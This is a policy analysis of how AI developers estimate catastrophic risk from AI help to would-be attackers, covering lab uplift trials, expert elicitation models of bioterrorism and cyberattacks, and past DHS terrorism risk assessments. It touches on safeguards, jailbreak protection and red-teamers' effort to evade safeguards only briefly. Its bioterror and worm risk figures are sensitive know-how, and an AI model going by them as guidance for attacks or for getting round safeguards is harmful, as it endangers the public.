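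In a study by Zhang and colleagues, 57 novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. AI raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper reports this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI did better than experts who had only the internet.

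The study's design was weaker than the laboratory trial's. Ten participants did all the short-answer problems, alternating between working with and without AI, so those results depend heavily on a few people. Both studies used several of the same models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so better AI is unlikely to explain the larger effect.

A more likely explanation is that in a written problem, an expert has already described the situation in the right terms, so a novice can pass the description straight to the model. In a laboratory, the novice first has to notice that something has gone wrong and then describe it. A photograph might help with the description, but 40 percent of the AI group in the laboratory trial never uploaded an image.

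AI also helps less when people already have the relevant information. Zhang and colleagues found no gain on only one set of problems, a long virology task for which they had given both groups the key research paper. They suggest that having the paper removed most of the advantage of using AI, though mistakes in the instructions and refusals by the models also make the result harder to interpret.

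Laboratory work also requires manual skill, which is hard to learn from text. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans), a reanalysis by the research groups SecureBio and RAND, found that poor manual skill was only part of the problem. The reanalysis used the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task, which begins with choosing materials and a method, a step that can be done entirely on a computer.

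Hong and colleagues counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the correct materials. Only 12 of the 56 (21 percent) completed the task, so the practical work looked like the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made a final attempt that could have worked, and the 12 who completed the task are 41 percent of that group. Some of the others might have failed at the practical work anyway, so Rodriguez and colleagues treat 41 percent as an upper estimate.

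How long the trial's result stays valid depends on why the novices failed. A lack of manual skill would hold them back whichever model they used, at least while the help comes as text. Bad advice stops being a barrier once the models improve, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found. They also found that the 2025 models did much worse with poorly worded questions, the kind novices ask.

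### From volunteers to attackers

Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating worst-case risk. Attackers might differ from the volunteers in motivation, although the volunteers did make an effort. The organisers paid them by the hour, with a bonus for finishing, and 84 percent attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. The rules probably held the volunteers back more than any lack of motivation did. Volunteers could not study the tasks at home or ask anyone for help, and an attacker can do both. That would probably raise success rates with and without AI, so the effect on the ratio between those rates is unclear.

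The volunteers may also have been more able than a typical novice. Half came from biological fields, and those who took a reasoning test scored about 15 points above the average of 100. Higher scorers were more successful at growing cells. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI helped some kinds of people more than others, but they could check this only for growing cells. The uplift model depends most on a few unusually determined people, and a comparison of four successes with five can't show how much AI helps them.

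Time is a bigger difference, because the volunteers had 156 hours over eight weeks, while most of the deaths in the worked example come from attempts that last six months or more. A trial gives one point on each curve, and the developer has to guess the rest. More people in the AI group had completed 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. With another four months, that lead might have led to more successes, or the internet group might have caught up.

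The harmless tasks were also easier than a real attack. The volunteers had an equipped laboratory with the materials in stock, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. Real attempts would succeed far less often than 5 percent of the time, and no trial could measure such a low rate directly. At the 0.065 percent in the worked example, a group of 10,000 novices would produce six or seven successes. The developer therefore has to assume that a ratio measured on easy tasks also holds for hard ones. That assumption could understate the risk, because the trial left out planning and obtaining materials, which may be closer to the written work where AI helped most.

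Trial results also go out of date quickly. Four new frontier models launched during the trial, according to an account by one of its organisers published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Participants got the last of these models only in the final week. The results came out six months later, when the models participants had mostly used were no longer the best available.

Companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so any full trial they can cite at release will have tested an older model. They can quickly rerun tests that involve no people, such as OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks from November 2026. But strong scores on tests without people led many experts to expect more uplift in 2025 than the trial found.

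### Larger trials, better help and cautious estimates

A larger trial would narrow the interval. With the same kind of statistical test, researchers would need about 350 people per group for a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. They would need about 1,600 per group to detect a rise to 1.42 times the original rate. According to the METR account, the 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant. At that rate, the two larger trials would cost about $9 million and $40 million, though some costs wouldn't grow with the number of people. The organiser considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, since the trial took four people more than a year.

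Researchers can also learn more from each participant by recording how far they get. When Hong and colleagues did this, the probability that AI had helped people progress was between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task. But a risk calculation is based on completed attacks, so someone would have to estimate how often extra progress leads to one.

Neither approach keeps the results from going out of date. The organiser proposes running a trial of several models about every six months and using the results to check the quicker tests that companies run on every release. If a trial finds more uplift than expected, the company tightens its safeguards. Until then, the public bears the extra risk, possibly for months. The plan also works only for models that a company hosts.

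Giving participants better help would address the worry that the volunteers used AI badly. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices could have got more out of the models. Organisers could offer longer training, better software or a helper skilled at getting answers from AI. However, practice alone may not be enough, since people in the laboratory trial who used AI more were not clearly more successful. A trial with expert help could also overstate the risk, because participants would have more support than the novice in the threat model. If the helper knows biology, the organisers must give the internet group the same help, or they can't separate the helper's effect from the AI's.

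The easiest option is to use the upper limit of the interval, 2.62, instead of the central estimate. In the worked example, this raises the added risk from 5 to 21 deaths a year. The upper limit allows for the small number of people in the trial, but not for newer models, longer attempts or harder tasks. A developer who wants a conservative estimate has to add a further margin for those, and rely on expert judgement to set its size.

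## Estimates drawn from experts and forecasters

Developers have to use expert elicitation to estimate how many people will try to cause a disaster next year, how long they will keep trying, and how many people would die if they succeeded, because no test or trial can show these numbers. Expert elicitation means asking specialists for estimates in a structured way and combining their answers. Many studies also ask superforecasters, people who have predicted world events exceptionally well but may know little about the subject.

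### From a trial result to deaths per year

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, works through the whole calculation for one kind of attack. It covers only lone attackers, meaning individuals or groups of up to five who take no orders from a state or a terrorist organisation, and only infectious diseases that would kill more than 10,000 people within three years. It excludes larger groups, states and anthrax, so its result is at most part of the total biological risk.

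The model multiplies six factors:

expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

A is the number of people who have enough money to try. L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory, and O is the share of those who could also manage the practical side, such as avoiding the police. R is the share who would try in a given year. E is the chance that a release turns into an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does.

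Righetti then supposes that two trials have produced worrying results. In one, AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. In the other, it helps them write attack plans that a panel of national security judges rates as satisfactory. This hypothetical scenario includes no safeguards. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models found no sign of a gain that large.

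The table shows Righetti's central values for three groups of people. An arrow marks the values that the scenario changes. The last row is the product of the rows above it.

| Factor | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Graduates in science, engineering or maths | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people with the money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
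| O: could manage the rest | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| R: would try, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| **Chance of an attack per year** | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.05% → 1.0% |

(Righetti's summary tables label O as the share of people whom someone would catch or stop, but the calculation uses it as the share who succeed.)

The last row adds up to a yearly chance of attack of about 0.8 percent without the AI gain and 5.7 percent with it. Righetti puts E at 20 percent for everyone, so the chance of an epidemic rises from about 0.16 to 1.1 percent. The published medians are almost the same: 0.15 percent a year without the AI gain (90 percent range 0.02 to 1.4) and 1.0 percent with it (0.15 to 13). Yearly deaths rise from 2,000 (146 to 35,000) to 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000).

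In this scenario, the number of people able to carry out an attack grows elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk grows only sevenfold. Biologists with PhDs account for most of the risk without AI, and AI adds least to what they can do.

The trials could measure only part of this increase. Righetti also assumes that when success becomes easier, twice as many graduates and others will try. Without that assumption, the chance of an epidemic would rise to about 0.7 percent instead of 1.1 percent. Nearly half of the increase therefore comes from a guess about motivation, which Clymer and colleagues hold fixed in their uplift model.

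### How a guess about attackers gets its number

The amount of evidence behind each input varies greatly. Righetti bases A on official US statistics on degrees and household wealth, which he scales up to the world. D is based on centuries of records of natural epidemics.

How long attackers persist is harder to estimate. Righetti looked at how long past terrorists had prepared, asked experts and superforecasters for estimates, and checked the answers against how long people stick to diets and gym memberships. Righetti estimated that, of the attackers who put in at least a month, about 32 percent would continue for three months, 8 percent for a year and 4 percent for two years. The 90 percent range for the two-year estimate is 1 to 20 percent.

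Righetti uses these figures only to help estimate L, but a developer also needs them to estimate f(t), the uplift model's distribution of how long attempts last. The worked example assumed that 5 percent of attempts last two years, which gave an added risk of 13 deaths a year with safeguards. The added risk would be 5 deaths a year if that share were 1 percent and 43 if it were 20 percent, with the share of one-month attempts adjusted to compensate. Red-teaming would not narrow that range.

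R is the weakest input. Righetti estimated it mainly from reference classes, sets of comparable past events that supply a rate. Past cases in which terrorists might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they had been able to make one suggest about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates per year. The other main comparison is attempts to assassinate American presidents, which Righetti judges to be about as common, and which give a rate of about 0.1. The table's value, 0.03, lies between the two.

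The assassination rate may be wrong. Righetti gives it as about 32 attempts per 400 million person-years, but 32 is also the report's count of all such plots since the Second World War. Americans have lived roughly 19 billion person-years since then, which would make the rate nearly 50 times lower.

Other evidence suggests that rates from public records are too low. There have been about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it. If they are right, the public record misses at least 29 out of 30 of these people.

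Survey answers on R were higher still and varied enormously. Righetti thought some of them unreasonable, suspected respondents had misread the question, and gave the reference classes more weight. That may have been wise, but it means the final figure reflects one person's view of which experts to believe.

The survey answers for E fell into two clusters because respondents disagreed about whether scientists already know of a virus that would cause an epidemic if released. A median between the two clusters may not match anyone's opinion. Righetti mostly set the survey aside and relied heavily on private conversations with experts, partly because the details are sensitive. Readers have to take E largely on trust, though they can check A against published statistics.

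### What a range this wide can decide

Righetti produced the ranges by Monte Carlo simulation. The computer draws a random value for each factor from the distribution the analyst chose for it, multiplies the values together and records the result. After 100,000 repetitions, the middle result is the median, and the 90 percent range leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent.

Suppose the threshold T is $100 billion a year, the figure Righetti takes from OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Righetti values the added deaths in the scenario at about $100 billion a year, with a range from $10 billion to $1 trillion. The harm could be anywhere from a tenth of the threshold to ten times the threshold, so the estimate can't settle whether the model exceeds it. If the threshold were $1 billion, the model would clearly exceed it, because the whole range lies above $1 billion.

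A threshold on expected harm requires a single number, the mean over all the possibilities, however wide the range. Righetti's 2,000 and 14,000 are the wrong numbers to use because they are medians, although the report calls them expected deaths. The mean is much higher because a few enormous results raise it without changing the median.

The published ranges allow a rough estimate of the difference. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

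σ = ln(upper limit / lower limit) / 3.29

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

Both of Righetti's ranges for deaths give a σ of about 1.7, so each mean is about four times its median. Expected deaths would be about 8,000 a year without the AI gain and 58,000 with it, an added risk of about 50,000 deaths a year. If the developer subtracted one median from the other, the added risk would be 12,000. In dollars, a model exactly at the $100 billion threshold when measured by medians would be at more than $400 billion when measured by means.

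Comparing the mean with T gives a definite answer, but that answer can depend on the worst results, which have the least evidence behind them. In a distribution this wide, the worst 5 percent of results supply about half of the mean. For example, most estimates that Righetti reviewed put the average death toll of a natural epidemic between 1 million and 4.5 million. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. A company that wants to pass and a critic who wants it to fail could each defend a choice about these extreme cases that favors their side.

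### Nine models of computer attacks

There is more data on computer crime than on bioterrorism, but most of it is from before criminals widely used AI. Murray and colleagues used past data and expert review to estimate the harm from their nine kinds of attack without AI, but they needed judgement to estimate how much harm AI adds.

Murray and colleagues asked experts for estimates tied to test results. They told each expert the hardest task that an AI system could complete on a standard hacking test. The expert then assumed that attackers had that system and estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each would make, the chance of success at each step or the damage. Anyone can then look up a new model's test score and read off the predicted risk. The approach works less well for steps such as deceiving an employee, because the two tests they chose don't cover them.

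Murray and colleagues ran a Delphi study for one of the nine attack models, in which a criminal group locks the files of a small or medium-sized business and demands a ransom. In a Delphi study, experts give estimates separately, discuss their differences and then estimate again. The researchers approached 43 security specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For each estimate, each specialist gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. This attack model required 50 such estimates from each person in each round, so the researchers looked for a less laborious method for the other eight.

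Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates, with instructions to answer as five different security experts. A human specialist checked the results for implausible values. On the ransom attack, where a comparison was possible, the model's probability estimates were close to the human ones, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, were often much lower. It also gave narrower ranges and a lower total risk. The gap in total risk widened as the AI systems being assessed became more capable.

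Murray and colleagues describe the language model as more conservative than the humans because its risk estimates were lower, but in a safety case a conservative estimate is one that errs towards higher risk. A developer who replaced the experts with the model would get a lower risk estimate and appear more certain of it. The five invented experts also share the same training, so they are likely to share mistakes that five real people would not share.

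The human experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100 percent, while an estimate of the number of attackers has no upper limit. Total risk is the product of all these factors, so disagreement about quantities can account for most of the uncertainty in the total.

Murray and colleagues combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, taking all the values in each repetition from the same expert. An expert who expects many attackers may also expect them to do a lot of damage. Mixing values from different experts would hide that link and make the final range too narrow.

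### Asking about the total directly

Experts can also estimate the total risk directly, without estimating each factor. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) uses both methods. A worm is a malicious program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. The two best-known recent worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, both date from 2017, and Halstead and Righetti estimate that they caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage, respectively.

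Between 17 and 21 security experts and superforecasters took part in each round of the survey. They considered a future in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working alone for three months, to write the kind of break-in code that such worms depend on. They assumed by default that anyone could download the AI model and that it had no safeguards.

The factor-by-factor model implied that the first major worm attack would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected damage. When asked directly, respondents put the total from all such attacks in the tens of billions of dollars, two to five times the level without the AI gain. Their median estimate of the chance that a worm would do at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled.

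The groups broadly agreed on the total risk but disagreed substantially about its parts, especially how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable mid-level criminals are. This is a reason for caution about the total, because people who disagree about the inputs can reach similar totals if their errors happen to cancel or if they started from an overall figure that felt right.

The survey also covered safeguards. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that keeping the model on the company's servers, with refusals and protection against jailbreaks, would reduce the risk compared with an unrestricted download. They thought the same of giving defenders the model four months before everyone else. But respondents disagreed widely about how much either policy would help, so a developer can't get a reliable percentage reduction from answers like these. Several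 commented that safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers, and some doubted that four months was long enough.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports on the largest panel for biological risk. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how AI capabilities and various countermeasures would change that chance. The specialists' median estimate rose from 0.3 to 1.5 percent a year assuming AI reached several milestones, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

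| Source | Event | Yearly chance without AI gain | With AI gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Lone attacker causes more than 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | 1.05% | 7 |
| Median of Righetti's 11 reviewers | Same | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6 |
| Median of the institute's 46 specialists | Any human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 |

The similarity between the ratios is partly a coincidence, because the institute's question was about deadlier epidemics, was not limited to lone attackers, and specified different AI capabilities.

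### No reference class and no track record

Critics object that these figures aren't probabilities in any useful sense. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire because many similar houses have burned. Nobody has a set of similar cases for AI-assisted epidemics, so the estimate depends on which substitute the analyst picks. In Righetti's estimate of O, the substitutes range from plots against presidents, about 6 percent of which succeeded, to sophisticated robberies, 78 percent of which did.

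The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised this objection in 2024 against estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Righetti cites their advice that forecasters should explain clearly how they reached their forecasts. The risk of bioterrorism is somewhat easier to estimate than that of extinction because there have been some attempts, though very few.

There is also no way to check who is good at such forecasts. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of an epidemic at 0.15 percent and another at 1.5 percent. The first estimate implies a 98.5 percent chance of a decade without an epidemic, and the second implies an 86 percent chance, so a decade without one would be consistent with both. By the rule of three, it would take about 200 years without an epidemic to rule out the higher figure with 95 percent confidence, and by then the technology would be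 very different.

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were settled quickly and had many comparable events to draw on. That record shows that they weigh evidence well and avoid overconfidence, but not that they can tell a one-in-1,000 chance from a one-in-10,000 chance.

Tests of AI capability forecasts have had mixed results so far. The organisers of the laboratory trial expected far more people to succeed, both with and without AI, than did. Respondents to the worm survey, by contrast, seem to have underestimated AI. The median expert expected it to reach the specified level of hacking skill in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected this in 2029. Halstead and Righetti write that both dates now look too late, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos made dramatic progress in 2026. They don't think the level has been reached, since no version without strong safeguards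 was public when they wrote, but they find it hard to rule out that such a version would reach it. Because the errors are in opposite directions, a developer can't correct for them by shifting every expert estimate up or down.

### What defenders can salvage

Defenders of the method reply that it is more honest to publish a wide range than to describe the risk with a confident adjective. Decision-makers can at least see from the range that the highest plausible risk is 200 times the lowest. Explicit inputs also let outsiders find specific problems, such as the possible error in the assassination rate.

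They can also use the model to find out which inputs matter. Righetti varied two of them for science graduates. Raising only the share who could make a virus, to 10 percent, left the median below 10,000 deaths a year. Raising only the rate of attempts, to one per million, left it below 33,000. Raising both pushed it above 100,000. An agency with information about people's intentions could use this result to decide what to investigate, even if it distrusted every absolute figure.

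Such estimates may be most useful for comparison. If Righetti's values for R are all ten times too high, the risks with and without AI are both ten times too high, but the sevenfold ratio between them stays the same. This helps a company choose between two sets of safeguards, or decide whether biological or computer risks deserve more of its budget.

However, comparisons avoid only the errors that affect both sides equally. Righetti's 90 percent range for how often biologists with PhDs would try runs from 0.03 to 3 per million a year. With the other central values unchanged, the ratio would be about 17 at the low end and less than 3 at the high end. A safety case that claims risk is below T also needs more than a ratio, because that claim is about the absolute level of risk.

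### When experts agree

Agreement is good evidence of accuracy if people reached the same answer separately and from different information. The panels described here fall well short of that. Righetti's 11 reviewers read a draft of the report, including its reasoning, before giving their numbers, and respondents in the worm survey saw an earlier version of the same report. Righetti acknowledges the trade-off between informing people and anchoring them, or drawing their answers towards a number they have already seen.

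The panels also overlap, so the three rows of the table above are not three independent estimates. Righetti used the Forecasting Research Institute's survey as one source for the model, and the institute recommended the five superforecasters among the reviewers because they had given good answers to that survey.

Adding more people can't remove an error that they all share. Suppose each expert is typically wrong by a factor of ten, and half of that error (measured as variance on a logarithmic scale) comes from assumptions common to the field. With n experts, the typical error of their average, in powers of ten, is

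√(0.5 + 0.5/n)

For 46 experts, the typical error of the average comes to about 0.71 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. If their errors were fully independent, the average would typically be off by a factor of only 1.4. Raising the number of experts to 1,000 would barely reduce the factor of five.

There is also less agreement than the medians suggest. In some cases, two of Righetti's reviewers gave non-overlapping 90 percent ranges for the same factor. Among the six specialists, the median chance of an epidemic tripled in the AI scenario, from 0.2 to 0.6 percent, while median deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. This can happen because the middle answer to each question may come from a different person, so the medians together need not reflect any one person's view.

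Parry and colleagues found that forecasts of biological risk moved much closer together after respondents saw the results of the laboratory trial and one another's forecasts. Because respondents saw both, it is hard to tell how much of the convergence was a response to the evidence, which would be a good sign, and how much may have been conformity. A panel could measure the two effects separately by collecting new forecasts after showing the trial results, and again after revealing what the other respondents had said.

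## Earlier attempts to calculate the risk of terrorism

Governments were using experts' probability estimates to calculate the risk of terrorist attacks long before AI companies had reason to. A 2004 presidential directive required the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess the risk of biological attacks every two years, and DHS finished its first assessment in 2006. A dispute followed over whether a person who can change plans has a fixed probability of taking any given action.

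### Seventeen stages from decision to disaster

DHS took its method from nuclear engineering, where analysts use event trees to estimate how often a reactor might fail. An event tree starts with one event and branches at each later event, and every branch has a probability. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along a path to get the chance of that sequence, multiplies that chance by the harm at the end, and adds up the results for all the paths.

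DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the assessment. The council's committee published its findings in 2008 as *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change*. In the chapter *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, the committee counted 17 stages in the tree. The attacker makes a choice at 12 of them, and the authorities may detect or stop the attack at the other five.

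DHS built a separate event tree for each of 28 biological agents, the largest with 192,928 scenarios. Dozens of weapons specialists supplied ranges for the probabilities, and a computer solved each tree 500 times with values drawn from those ranges. Long paths can have very small probabilities. For example, a path with 17 stages and a 50 percent branch at each has a probability of about 1 in 131,000.

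DHS's main product was a chart that ranked biological agents by expected deaths. DHS divided every result by the total, so that the average risks added up to one, and left the divisor out of its report. The chart would have looked the same if every risk had been ten times higher. It could help a government decide which disease to prepare for first, but nobody could compare its values with a risk threshold.

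### The objection and the department's answer

The committee mainly objected that DHS had treated attackers' decisions as random events whose probabilities didn't depend on how much harm each choice would do. Unlike an earthquake, an attacker might look for the city with the weakest buildings. The committee wanted DHS to calculate the probability of each choice as part of the analysis instead of using it as an input.

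In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, for example, five of the committee's members (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) wrote that experts using this method before September 2001 would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as a target and to airliners as weapons. In their view, multiplying these probabilities would have made the risk look insignificant.

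The example is a weaker objection than it seems. Almost any attack looks improbable in advance if it is described in enough detail, and a low probability for one scenario is not a mistake if the analyst also adds the probabilities of the thousands of others. The example is a stronger objection to using probabilities that ignore consequences, because the hijackers chose their targets for the damage they could do.

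The committee also found that the model of how epidemics spread was far more detailed than the data could support, and that officials couldn't easily use the assessment to compare defences. One of its 13 recommendations was that DHS stop basing decisions on the assessment until it had corrected the deficiencies.

DHS (2008) disputed much of this in a reply to a draft of the review. It said that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and reasoning when they gave their probabilities, and that one committee member had agreed in a meeting that this was possible. It accepted only one of the alleged mathematical errors and said that this error had no effect on the results. A simpler analysis that DHS ran alongside the event tree confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the priorities. This suggests that the ranking didn't depend much on how DHS combined its information, but it can't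 show that the information was right. In public, DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later assessments.

### Closing one of two routes

Even if the analysts allowed for attackers' reasoning and got every probability right, their figures could still mislead anyone who used them to choose a defence, because the defence changes what attackers do.

In an invented example, ten people a year attempt an attack, and each successful attack kills 1,000 people. Eight use route A, which works 5 percent of the time. The other two lack the skills for A and use route B, which works 4 percent of the time. The government can afford either to cut the success rate on A to 0.5 percent or to halve the rate on both routes.

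| Defence | Expected deaths if nobody changes route | Expected deaths if people on A move to B when B works better |
|---|---|---|
| None | 480 | 480 |
| Close A almost completely | 120 | 400 |
| Halve success on both routes | 240 | 240 |

With fixed probabilities, closing A appears to save 360 lives a year, but it saves 80 if all eight people move to B. Halving both rates gives nobody a reason to move, because A still works slightly better than B, so the calculated benefit holds. Closing A is better than halving both rates only if fewer than about 43 percent of the people on A would switch.

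Some of the benefit here remains despite displacement, because people who were already using their best route can't gain by having to leave it.

### What the attacker knows

The two-route example assumes that the government knows how well each route works. Brown and Cox (2011) drop that assumption in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Gerald Brown had sat on the review committee.

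In the main example, an attacker chooses between plan A, which has a 30 percent chance of success, and plan B, which has a 60 percent chance. Without protection, either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. A conventional analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B and recommends heavy protection against it.

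But the attacker may be able to find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 40 percent chance of learning that it wouldn't, in which case the attacker tries A. Heavy protection against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, and light protection against both saves 576,000. The best defence therefore depends on how much the attacker can learn. The figures that Brown and Cox use imply these expected deaths:

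| Defence | Attacker can learn nothing useful | Attacker can learn whether B would work | Attacker can learn whether each would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy protection against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light protection against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

(The last column assumes that the attacker chooses A if both plans would work.)

A defender who doesn't know which column applies can choose the defence with the least bad worst case, which here is light protection against both. Brown and Cox recommend this approach, called robust optimisation. However, if the attacker can learn nothing, the cautious choice results in 60,000 extra deaths. The approach also gives a lot of influence to whoever decides which possibilities go in the table, because one extreme column can determine the choice.

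Brown and Cox also say that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because some attacks then no longer look worth trying. But by their own numbers, this research raises the chance of a successful attack from 60 to 72 percent. The chance of an attack falls from 100 to 72 percent, but every attack now succeeds.

Attackers may also learn from the risk assessment itself. Suppose the defender publishes a list of attacks in order of likelihood. An attacker who expects strong defences against the top entries and thinks the bottom ones would fail might pick something from the middle. The attacks ranked most likely would then have no chance of happening. Another attacker might trust the list and choose the attack ranked most likely to succeed, in which case a list in random order would have been just as accurate.

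Records of past attacks can mislead in a similar way. Brown and Cox invented these figures:

| Attackers | Successes by route A | Successes by route B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| **All** | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Route B works better for both groups, and A looks more dangerous in the last row only because elite attackers mostly used it. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A defender who sees only the last row would conclude that A is the more dangerous route and might close it. If everyone then moved to B, the rates in the last row imply that successes would fall from 615 to about 230, but the separate rates for each group imply that they would rise to about 1,030.

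This example doesn't explain why elite attackers used A a thousand times when B worked so much better. Attackers who wanted to succeed would already have switched to B, unless it cost more or they rarely had the chance to try it. The paper's examples are all hypothetical, so they show that fixed probabilities can be badly wrong but not how often they are.

### The defence of probabilities

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the DHS approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. They weren't neutral, because Steven Bennett had managed the assessment and two of his co-authors had polled other specialists for the department's reply to the committee. They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, for natural hazards as well as for terrorism.

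This is a good answer to the objection that human choices can't have probabilities. An analyst who is unsure what attackers know can list the possibilities and take a weighted average. In the example with plans A and B, an analyst who knew that the attacker could research B would predict a 60 percent chance of B and 40 percent of A.

Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what attackers know, and want them to do more of it. They object to replacing such a model with a single expert judgement. In their response to Ezell and colleagues, they write that asking intelligence analysts to consider what terrorists know "may be worse than useless" when the terrorists know things the analysts don't. But the defender still has to decide where to spend the budget, and without any weights on the possibilities can only plan for the worst case.

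The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. A fixed probability can be a fair summary of the risk under today's defences, but it is poor at predicting the effect of a new defence because attackers will respond to that defence.

### Models that calculate the attacker's choice

*Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, another chapter of the review, proposes three alternatives to the event tree. The simplest keeps the tree, but at each of the attacker's decisions the computer takes the branch with the greatest expected damage instead of drawing one at random.

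The second is a game in three moves. The defender chooses investments d, the attacker sees them and chooses an attack a, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever response m those investments allow. The defender looks for the d that gives

min over d of { max over a of [ damage(d, a) − max over m of mitigated(d, a, m) ] }

where mitigated(d, a, m) is the amount of damage that the response prevents. The third model, also based on game theory, treats the consequences as uncertain.

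All three need an assumption about what attackers want. The committee assumed that attackers try to maximise the same harm that defenders try to minimise, and cited a captured al-Qaeda training manual as evidence. It pointed out that if attackers have a different aim, defenders do better than the model predicts. The assumption is therefore conservative in the sense a safety case requires.

DHS replied that it was also unrealistic to assume that terrorists know which early choices will eventually do the most damage, since even the government's own models can't always predict this. A realistic model would need data on what attackers believe the consequences will be, and DHS said that no such data existed. This reply would be weaker today if an AI assistant could help attackers compare plans.

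Adversarial risk analysis is a compromise between the two positions. The analyst assigns probabilities to attackers' aims and beliefs, works out the best choice for each kind of attacker, and averages the results. Suppose that in the two-route example, the analyst thinks 60 percent of the attackers using route A would choose whichever route is most likely to succeed, and 40 percent know only A. Closing A would then leave 288 expected deaths, still more than the 240 left by halving both success rates. The analyst is still guessing, but about what attackers want and can do, so the predicted choices change when the defences change.

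None of this work gives the number of attempts per year. The committee's decision-tree model leaves out how often terrorists attack, so it estimates harm per attack rather than per year. A developer with a yearly threshold would have to get the number of attempts from another source.

### A forecast at even odds

Experts have also forecast terrorism without modeling attackers. Righetti cites a survey that US senator Richard Lugar published in 2005, in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 percent.

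Terrorists carried out no nuclear or mass-casualty biological attack in those five years. But insurgents in Iraq added chlorine to bombs in 2007, so whether the forecast came true depends partly on what counts as an attack.

Even five years without an attack would not have refuted the experts' forecast of 50 percent. Suppose someone in 2005 had found that forecast and an estimate of 5 percent equally believable. Five years without an attack had a 50 percent chance if the experts were right and a 95 percent chance if the lower estimate was right, so that person should have moved only to about 66 percent confidence in the lower estimate. Ruling out a steady risk as high as the experts' with 95 percent confidence would take about 22 years without an attack.

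The forecast might also have been reasonable when the experts made it but turned out wrong because governments took such warnings seriously. This defence is hard to test, and a forecaster could use it to excuse any false alarm. The survey gives some reason to suspect that experts overestimate such risks, but very little information about the size of the error.

Forecasters can still disagree when they use a formula. Righetti notes that two analysts of nuclear terrorism, Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, used similar models but reached vastly different conclusions.

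### What applies to an AI developer

The adaptive-attacker objection affects some parts of the uplift model more than others. Red-teamers choose whatever gets them past the safeguards, so the estimate of the effort needed to evade the safeguards already reflects adaptation. The objection applies more strongly to the number of attempts, their length and the route, which experts set as fixed inputs, much like the probabilities in the DHS tree.

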